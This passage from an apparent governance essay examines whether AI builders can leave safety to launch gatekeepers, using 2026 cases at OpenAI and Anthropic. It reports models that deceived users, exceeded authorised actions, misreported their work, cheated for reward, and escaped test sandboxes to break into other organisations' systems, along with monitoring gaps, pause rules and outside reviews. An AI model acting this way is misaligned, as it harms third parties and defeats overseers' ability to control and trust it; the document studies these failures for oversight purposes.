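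OpenAI pointed out that Astra mostly did these things when instructed to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. That is a reasonable defence, since a model that rarely misbehaves needs less watching, but evidence of good behaviour is less convincing from a model that is better at hiding bad behaviour. The people who approved the launch evidently knew about the problem and went ahead anyway, with extra monitoring. They may have been right, but OpenAI alone decided how much risk to accept.

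### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed the report the same day.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions accurately. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

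These faults are worse together. For example, a user might ask the model to repair a payroll program, and it might give itself access to the staff records because that makes the job easier. If it then reports only the repair, the user may not know to undo the change, and the records may stay exposed for months. However, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, cautioned that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

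Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes OpenAI's decision to concerns "voiced by its researchers". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither Associated Press nor Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, names who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he had designated would normally have made it. Jain may have made the decision, or may only have been speaking for the company.

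The Associated Press describes OpenAI's decision as a delay, while The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) calls it a cancellation. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI gave up on releasing GPT-6.1 but planned to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, which kept most of the training.

The timing was painful because OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. Jackson writes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models and that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. But OpenAI was cancelling an upgrade, which was much easier than cancelling its only new product of the year would have been. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had gone on sale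 less than four weeks earlier, and that two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, had launched the week before.

Jackson thinks the announcement was unlikely to be a bid for publicity, although a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. This is partly because of the investors' reaction. The failures were also embarrassing, and a company that wanted to boast would probably not announce that its model was more deceptive than the last one.

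This case gives the strongest support to builders who say that launch decisions are someone else's job. After the sycophancy affair of April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it apparently did so in this case. Its researchers reported a problem, and whoever had the power to act on the report did so, at some sacrifice. An OpenAI builder who saw this happen has better grounds for trusting the process than members of the Model Behavior team had when the company launched the flattering update despite their doubts.

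But the case gives less support to a builder who wants to leave safety to others. The gatekeepers stopped GPT-6.1 because researchers tested it and spoke up. If those researchers had kept quiet because the decision wasn't theirs, the gatekeepers might have approved the model.

### Should the company be deciding at all?

Jackson praises the cancellation but finds it "incredibly worrying that OpenAI is the one making this call at all". OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models during testing, and it apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson also objects to any AI company making this decision, because each has strong financial reasons to sell the best model on the market, and even a careful company cannot control what its rivals do. Jackson argues that without a regulator that can assess models before release, the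 public depends on the good intentions of companies that "have every reason to behave recklessly".

Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* contains comments from academics, most of whom agreed that the decision was right but the process unsatisfactory. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that outsiders needed a way to determine how OpenAI had made the decision, and that such choices should not depend only on a voluntary process. Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate withholding it. The comparison also supports Jackson's case, because carmakers do not decide for themselves how good brakes have to be.

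OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements, saying voluntary commitments are not enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. He also wants rules to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

A regulator might understand the models less well than the people who built them, and Barez warned that companies could capture regulation for their own benefit. But a regulator need not replace the company's gatekeepers. OpenAI could still cancel a model that the regulator would allow, and the regulator might stop one that OpenAI was unwilling to cancel.

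Jackson's argument is about how a society should protect itself, not whether one builder's trust is reasonable. A country should audit its banks rather than rely on their honesty, but a clerk whose bank had just refused a crooked deal would have some reason to trust its managers. The clerk should still trust them less when the next deal is much more profitable.

### Anthropic's restricted releases

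Gatekeepers can also allow a launch but limit who gets the model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, and released a safer version in June 2026. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

Anthropic has since made the arrangement routine. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use Mythos.

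Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's phased release of Astra followed a similar pattern. A company that restricts a release can still earn money from the model while withholding its most dangerous uses. A restricted release therefore costs the company less than a refusal to launch, and management can accept it more easily. For the same reason, it is weaker evidence that those managers would refuse a launch outright.

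A builder that restricts access makes some harms less likely but doesn't rule them out. Ruth's hospital would be safer if the criminals could get only the version with safeguards. Its safety would still depend on those safeguards working and on Anthropic checking its applicants properly.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend) and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

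This decision came much earlier in a model's development than the ones about Astra. It concerned *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, so it could also prevent harms that happen before any launch decision. Amodei's essay also announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model internally to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

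Anthropic's management chose to pause, and neither an outside gatekeeper nor a failed test seems to have forced it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of the essay, which attributes the decision only to "we" and describes it as proactive. Acting voluntarily is to Anthropic's credit, but it makes the delay hard to predict from the company's rules. In August Anthropic said that it did not need to pause if it followed its existing safeguards, but three months later it decided that it wanted a higher standard.

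Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety projects. The company made the announcement eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, so new investors shared the cost.

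The delay may have done little to slow AI down. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect may be so much shorter than the six-week delay partly because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime. The estimate does not measure whether the extra work will make the next model safer, which was the purpose of the delay. A builder at Anthropic should care more about that than about the number of days.

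### Why a few refusals do not give a success rate

These decisions show that somebody at OpenAI and Anthropic can stop or restrict a model and sometimes does, so builders there can no longer be accused of trusting gatekeepers who have never refused anything. But premise 3 of the excuse requires more, because the gatekeepers must stop the launches that are too dangerous. Judging how reliably they do this would require knowing what share of all proposed dangerous launches they stopped. The public knows roughly how many they stopped but has almost no idea how many were proposed.

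In September 2026, for example, OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models and cancelled a fourth, GPT-6.1. That refusal rate of one in four does not show what share of dangerous launches the gatekeepers caught. They caught all of them if GPT-6.1 was the only dangerous model, but only a quarter if all four were dangerous. A refusal can also be a false alarm, which stops no dangerous launch.

Some problems missed before a launch would eventually come to light through the harm they cause, but outside testing can find them sooner. In one possible example, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, on the day OpenAI confirmed it had cancelled GPT-6.1. Jackson reports that the institute found the model made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It invented fake identities to deceive software developers and put malicious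 code into their projects. But OpenAI's tests before the launch had suggested that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within bounds.

The two sets of tests covered different situations, so both could be accurate. Astra also often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, although Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, replied that Astra had attacked even targets it described as real. The findings suggest that the gatekeepers approved Astra without knowing about a serious fault, after the most careful review OpenAI had ever described in public, but they don't prove that the company should have withheld it.

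The known refusals also do not represent the situations that should worry Ruth most. OpenAI had other strong models on sale when it held back Astra and when it cancelled GPT-6.1, and Anthropic's delay did not affect its current products. No public case shows what either company would do if a rival were ahead and releasing the doubtful model were its only way to respond. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Predictability would help builders as well as the public, because builders have to decide whether to rely on the gatekeepers before they know what the gatekeepers will do.

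## Decisions that staff make themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI models that staff were testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the people who approve launches would never have had to consider it.

Premise 1 of Ruth's excuse, that a model can harm outsiders only if the company launches it, was therefore false. A test harmed outsiders, and the people who ran it or responded to its alarms made several of the decisions that allowed the harm.

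### Who decided what before the break-in

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each copy of a model worked as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other copies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face in search of answers to their tasks. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain.

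People had chosen the test and its safeguards, and they had several chances to stop it, though nobody told the agents to attack a company. That announcement and OpenAI's longer technical report give this sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Decision or omission | Who was responsible, as far as OpenAI discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the July tests | Switch off customer safeguards and let some agents work far longer than customers' agents can | Not named |
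| Before the July tests | Leave these tests outside the system that monitors models' reasoning | Not named |
| Late May | Notice agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, without a wider response following | "An internal team" |
| 27 June | Let a test continue after a security alert | On-call response staff |
| 5–6 July | Take a compromised internal service offline and rebuild it | Incident responders |
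| 7 July | Resume the hacking tests | Not named |
| 17 July | Ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its break-in affected OpenAI's data | Not named |
| 19–20 July | Stop the tests and tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably involved | Incident responders, for stopping the tests |
| 25 July | Stop all training and use of the prototype | Not named |

Switching off the safeguards was a reasonable choice, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. It also made OpenAI rely on the sandbox. The company had tested the sandbox, but the agents found flaws that nobody had known about.

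The choice of tasks made an escape more likely. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents were also more likely to try to escape the longer OpenAI let them work.

Some of the trouble began in training. Staff had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. In some training tasks it also earned rewards for cheating, which made further cheating more likely. OpenAI discovered much of this only when it later reviewed the records.

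The lack of monitoring is harder to defend. OpenAI already used software to read the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitors available in July would have worked. Still, a builder can propose extending a monitor to a dangerous test without waiting for a launch committee.

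### The warnings in May and June

OpenAI doesn't explain what the internal team did with its observation in late May. The team may have told nobody, or it may have told someone who didn't see why it mattered. The company's two accounts, published the same day, also differ slightly. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the announcement says they "should have".

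The decision on 27 June came closest to a gatekeeper's decision. A security tool had detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using an internal service to pass messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the test "was not required".

In their defence, a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alarm during one may look like a sign that the test is working. OpenAI was also still working out when staff should escalate a model's strange behaviour. But the agents had gained administrator access to the internal service the day before, and the service crashed a week later.

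Responders repaired the damage quickly, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet. Two groups of staff had already seen the message board, but the leaders in charge of the response had not known about it or understood why communication between the agents mattered.

This is the information problem from the first section, except that here the warning was about a live system, not a result in a team folder. The people who could have ordered a longer halt did not know something that people below them knew. If Ruth had been on the May team, she could hardly say that safety was entirely the gatekeepers' job, although it would matter a great deal whether she had tried to tell them.

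None of this was entirely new. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Anthropic and Meta models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after Anthropic and Meta accidentally left them outside a sandbox. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that OpenAI researchers were worried because the problem seemed "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). His account is second-hand, but it fits the dates OpenAI gave.

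### New rules for training

OpenAI's rules before July focused on launches. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models with Critical capability. *Not For Private Gain* could not determine whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier sandbox failures.

In August OpenAI gave the people who answer alarms a much clearer instruction. For the most severe alerts, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff had apparently needed a reason to stop and had not found one. OpenAI also promised to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

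In September OpenAI published guidelines for the stage before that, when a company decides whether to train a model at all. They cover frontier reinforcement learning, the training that rewards a model for high-scoring answers or completed tasks. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the procedure has these parts:

1. The training team writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that the run is safe enough, covering the model's behaviour, its containment and the monitoring.
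2. Another colleague writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
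5. If someone finds a new problem that undermines the safety case, such as a security flaw, staff start a plan to pause every affected run.

On paper, this adds a fairly strong check where there was none. The Safety Advisory Group can only advise on a launch, whereas the head of safety can single-handedly stop a training run. The reviewers all work for OpenAI, and those who lead research presumably want the run to go ahead. But each reviewer has a veto, so even the most cautious one must agree to the run.

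The weakness is that these are guidelines. OpenAI wrote that such documentation "should be required" and called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI was reportedly still putting the recommendations into practice. It had restarted its largest training run a month earlier, before it published the standard.

OpenAI's new alarm system was tested on 20 September, when an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a gap in the network controls. The Japanese news site *日本時事新聞* reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

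Two and a half hours is much better than the weeks that passed between the first warning in May and the end of the tests in July, but it is five times OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for its most severe alerts. Either staff missed that deadline or this alert did not count as most severe, which would be surprising for an agent that had reached the internet.

OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher who wrote the experiment included no way to stop it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes a move to offline training and an exercise in which the company's strongest models attacked the new defences. The models found new routes to the internet, so the exercise was worth running, and the defences should not be relied on alone.

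### New rules for internal use

In November OpenAI divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, the three stages set out in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. Staff test whether the model stays within its limits and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

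Moving a model from research to internal deployment should require a separate approval. Once deployed internally, a model can access the internet, staff messages, source code and the systems OpenAI runs on. A bad decision at this stage could harm people outside the company months before the launch committee meets, or change the software that later models depend on.

OpenAI had already learned this from another model, built to work on long tasks. After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. Staff regained access to the model some weeks later.

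*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises how little anyone has settled about when to resume. It reports a search of the literature on pauses that found no firm standard, only phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level", which leave open what is acceptable. The new safety review partly addresses this by requiring somebody to make the decision, but it doesn't specify what evidence is enough.

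Builders at OpenAI now have better reason than in June to rely on gatekeepers before a launch. But the same rules give builders more to do. They write the safety case, argue against it, answer the alarms and decide within half an hour whether to stop. They can't leave that decision to the launch committee after an alert.

### What staff can do about a launch

Builders have less control over launches, though they do have some. They mainly contribute evidence, such as the tests that led to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. A builder could also refuse to run a test or to hand over results. That might delay a launch, but it would usually be a poor way to make one safer. A manager can give the work to someone else, and the gatekeepers would know less in the meantime.

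Staff risk less by raising a concern inside the company than by refusing to work. OpenAI's recent rules make it easier to support a concern with evidence. During an investigation of serious misbehaviour by a model, staff may apply to see the raw records. Any employee can also nominate an incident for publication. But if colleagues disagree about publishing it, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes the final decision.

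Staff can also take concerns outside the company or leave it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company and never to mention that they had agreed to this. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After Vox reported the terms, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former staff from them.

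These terms also hurt people who had not signed them. A builder who wants to know whether the gatekeepers are any good would get the most useful answer from someone who has just resigned over safety, but for years those people had a financial reason not to give it. Staff who relied on OpenAI's gatekeepers in that period may have heard less criticism than existed. This strengthens their excuse, since they could not have known what was missing.

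### The Right to Warn letter and California's law

In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

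The letter's signatories asked companies for four things: no agreements that forbid criticism about risk; an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation; a culture that tolerates open criticism; and no retaliation against staff who go public after other routes have failed. They wanted better ways to warn the people who could stop a launch, and did not try to stop one themselves. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

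California wrote part of this into law in its frontier AI act, SB 53. Developers of frontier models may not retaliate against a protected employee who tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report the disclosures to their directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

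The law has two limits that matter for Ruth. First, it protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A red-teamer qualifies, but an engineer who makes a model better at writing software probably doesn't. Second, the threshold for a catastrophic danger is about as high as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so her fears about a hospital's records would not count. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a superior, but a reckless launch may not break any law.

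SB 53 also omits the letter's boldest request, protection for people who go to the press. The law is most useful to a safety tester who thinks the company has broken its own published framework, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. That employee can take the evidence to the attorney general without having to prove that a catastrophe is near.

### Employee action in 2026

The largest public action of the year concerned how customers would use the models. In February, more than 300 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. The signers wanted their own companies to refuse military use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

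OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract almost immediately. Altman said the contract respected both limits, and the company tightened the wording within days, after criticism from inside and outside. The signers failed to keep their companies united behind Anthropic, but they may have helped improve the contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract.

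A much smaller share of OpenAI's staff signed this letter than the November 2023 one, which nearly the whole company signed. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees by 2026, so even if all 300 signatures had come from OpenAI, they would have represented about 7% of its staff.

Resignations may have had more effect, if Andrew Freedman is right that more researchers would have left without the August pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems was among those who left, announcing his departure days before the Hugging Face break-in. But each departure also removes someone who could have noticed the next warning or written the next dissent report.

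### How little one builder can see or stop

Most builders are in a much weaker position than these examples suggest. Only a few people used OpenAI's prototype. Even the leaders handling the July incident did not know what the agents were doing, so an engineer on another team had almost no chance of finding out. Summaries of test results help with a launch, but by then somebody has already decided what to test and which results matter.

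Speaking up also carries risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Right to Warn letter, left OpenAI in 2024 without agreeing to its non-disparagement terms, and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He eventually kept it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent the board a memo about weak security, said the memo was part of the reason OpenAI dismissed him that year. OpenAI denied this. Whoever was right, the story can discourage a builder who has a mortgage or whose visa depends on the job.

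One person's objection rarely stops a launch. Several members of the Model Behavior team had doubts about the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under the September guidelines, a few senior leaders can veto a training run, and anyone else who wants it stopped has to persuade one of them.

If Ruth had been improving OpenAI's coding models in June 2026, she would probably have had a good excuse for the break-in at Hugging Face. She would not have known about the message board, taken part in the tests or been able to stop them. But saying "others decide whether to ship it" would have been irrelevant, because nobody was deciding whether to ship anything. A member of the on-call team who had advised that the test could go on could have said the same thing just as truthfully.

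## What outside reviews found about the gatekeepers

Ruth sees only part of what her gatekeepers do, so she might want an opinion from outside her company. During 2026, several outside groups assessed OpenAI and Anthropic. Some had only public documents, while others saw confidential material, but on terms the company had agreed to.

### OpenAI's part-time safety committee

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain published an assessment of how well OpenAI was keeping its promises to the attorneys general. Five people from two advocacy organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote it using public information. The group had opposed the restructuring that produced those promises and still calls it "a major loss for the public", so one would expect the group to look hard for faults. The assessment nevertheless marked OpenAI as compliant on the power of its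 Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to halt a release, because Zico Kolter had testified that the committee had used that power.

They were less satisfied with the committee's independence, because Kolter was still the only nonprofit director not on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second and had not done so by September. In July it had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer.

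Being a customer seems a fairly mild conflict of interest, since a faulty model could hurt the customer too. The overlap between the boards is more serious. Suppose a committee member approves the corporation's sales plan on Monday and on Tuesday has to decide whether to hold back the model that the plan depends on. The rules require her to consider only the mission when she decides about the model, but she still knows what a delay would do to the plan.

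The committee's members are also part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grants but had not appointed a chief executive. During the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the corporation as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety". This is an odd way to describe a nonprofit whose committee can halt a launch, but he was answering a question about research, so it may not reflect his full view of the nonprofit's role.

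The apparent lack of staff matters most for the condition of information. Kolter is a professor of machine learning and can presumably interpret a test of hacking ability. But in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which is more than a director with another full-time job can read. A director without staff has to rely on a summary from the managers whose decisions the director is supposed to check. Helen Toner was in roughly this position before the 2023 crisis.

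Not For Private Gain could be wrong about this, because OpenAI may not have announced who works for the committee. The corporation has to lend people and resources to the nonprofit under an agreement that OpenAI has not published. The group also couldn't find out whether the SSC's contractual right to approve safety decisions was in force, or whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. Builders at OpenAI could clear up some of this by asking around, for example about whether the committee has any staff.

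### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the story and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

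The two accounts agree on most of the facts. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams now looked after the separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ mainly on whether people who share a boss but work in different groups are still a team. The newspaper has not withdrawn its story.

For a builder, the label matters less than whether somebody still combines the results. Constantin worries that no single team now looks at them all together. A model might be only moderately good at biology but so good at hacking that it could break into a laboratory's computers and get the biological knowledge it lacks. A biology group and a hacking group might each pass it. Jain could catch the problem, and so could the Safety Advisory Group, which looks at every kind of risk. The new arrangement may even make testing within each field more competent,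 if full-time security specialists now run the hacking tests.

It does rely heavily on Jain, at a time when OpenAI had lost several experienced people. According to Axios, the recent departures included Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led work on keeping the company to its mission; and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of AI safety teams. A builder who trusted the gatekeepers in June because of who they were would have had to reconsider that trust in August.

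### METR's review of Anthropic

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's reasoning about risk more closely. In an August 2026 Risk Report on its models as of 15 July, the company rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. In February it had rated the same risk as very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

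Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating on behalf of METR, the nonprofit that had tested o3, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their only evidence from Anthropic was its internal version of the Risk Report, which contained examples missing from the public one. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop METR from publishing it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

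METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

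Anthropic could fairly answer that it had claimed only that the risk was low, not that it had ruled out misalignment, and that METR agreed the risk was low. This is mildly good news for premise 3 of Ruth's excuse. The gatekeepers judged that their models were not too dangerous, and a critical outsider thinks they were probably right.

But they may have been right for a reason that won't last. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, each gain in capability makes it less safe unless the safeguards improve too. A builder at Anthropic could rely on METR's agreement for the July models but not for a much stronger successor. And if the company's methods can't detect a higher risk, it might well rate the risk "low" in the next Risk Report even if the risk has gone up. This is a problem of competence for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who have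 to approve the report.

The finding about monitoring means that members of the public who read Anthropic's published report would have come away too confident and could not have known it. Builders at Anthropic who can read a fuller version have less excuse for being misled.

### What reviewers learned with more access

In an earlier Risk Report, from February, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR published an updated review alongside the original. So an outside reviewer can get a company to improve its written reasoning, though in this case the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already on sale.

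For the same topic in the August report, METR got far more access, including extensive data that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A company can miss a slight crossing without much harm, but an early warning is useful only if somebody notices it at the time, and METR's doubts came out in November.

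A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how this kind of access limits what the public can see. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern and, if sincere, one about safety as well as commerce. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reading of the evidence, much of which METR admits had several plausible interpretations.

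Preparing for a review can also reveal problems before the reviewer reads anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had reached the internet, and found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, staff were gathering records to share with METR in August when they noticed a set the search had missed. It included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as bad.

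For seven months, Anthropic's gatekeepers apparently did not know that one of their models had broken into a real system, and they approved Opus 4.6 during that time. Knowing might not have changed their decision, because the fault that allowed the break-in was in the test, which was mistakenly connected to the internet. But someone approving a launch would want to know about a break-in like this.

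Reviewers who read only a company's report are limited to what the company has noticed and written down. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had not run its biological weapons filters on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web puts the number of chats at 133 million and considers the gap the most serious item in the report. Anthropic's earlier assessments didn't mention the gap, so an outsider could not have found it by reading them.

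### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR were an accounting firm, conflict-of-interest rules would probably bar it from auditing Anthropic. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

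Gyges wrote in September, before METR's two autumn reviews of the August report. Those reviews are some evidence against the first charge, because people protecting their friends would be unlikely to call a Risk Report far from adequate. But friendship can also lead a reviewer to give a company the benefit of the doubt on a close question, such as whether the risk was low. The reviews don't address the point about authority. In the essay that Gyges attacks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded reviewers to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor for finding too much, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. Doing so would bring bad publicity, which may be enough to protect METR most of the time.

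### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Amodei had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on 12 September Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations that would take part in a pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
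- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's internal tests pick up deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

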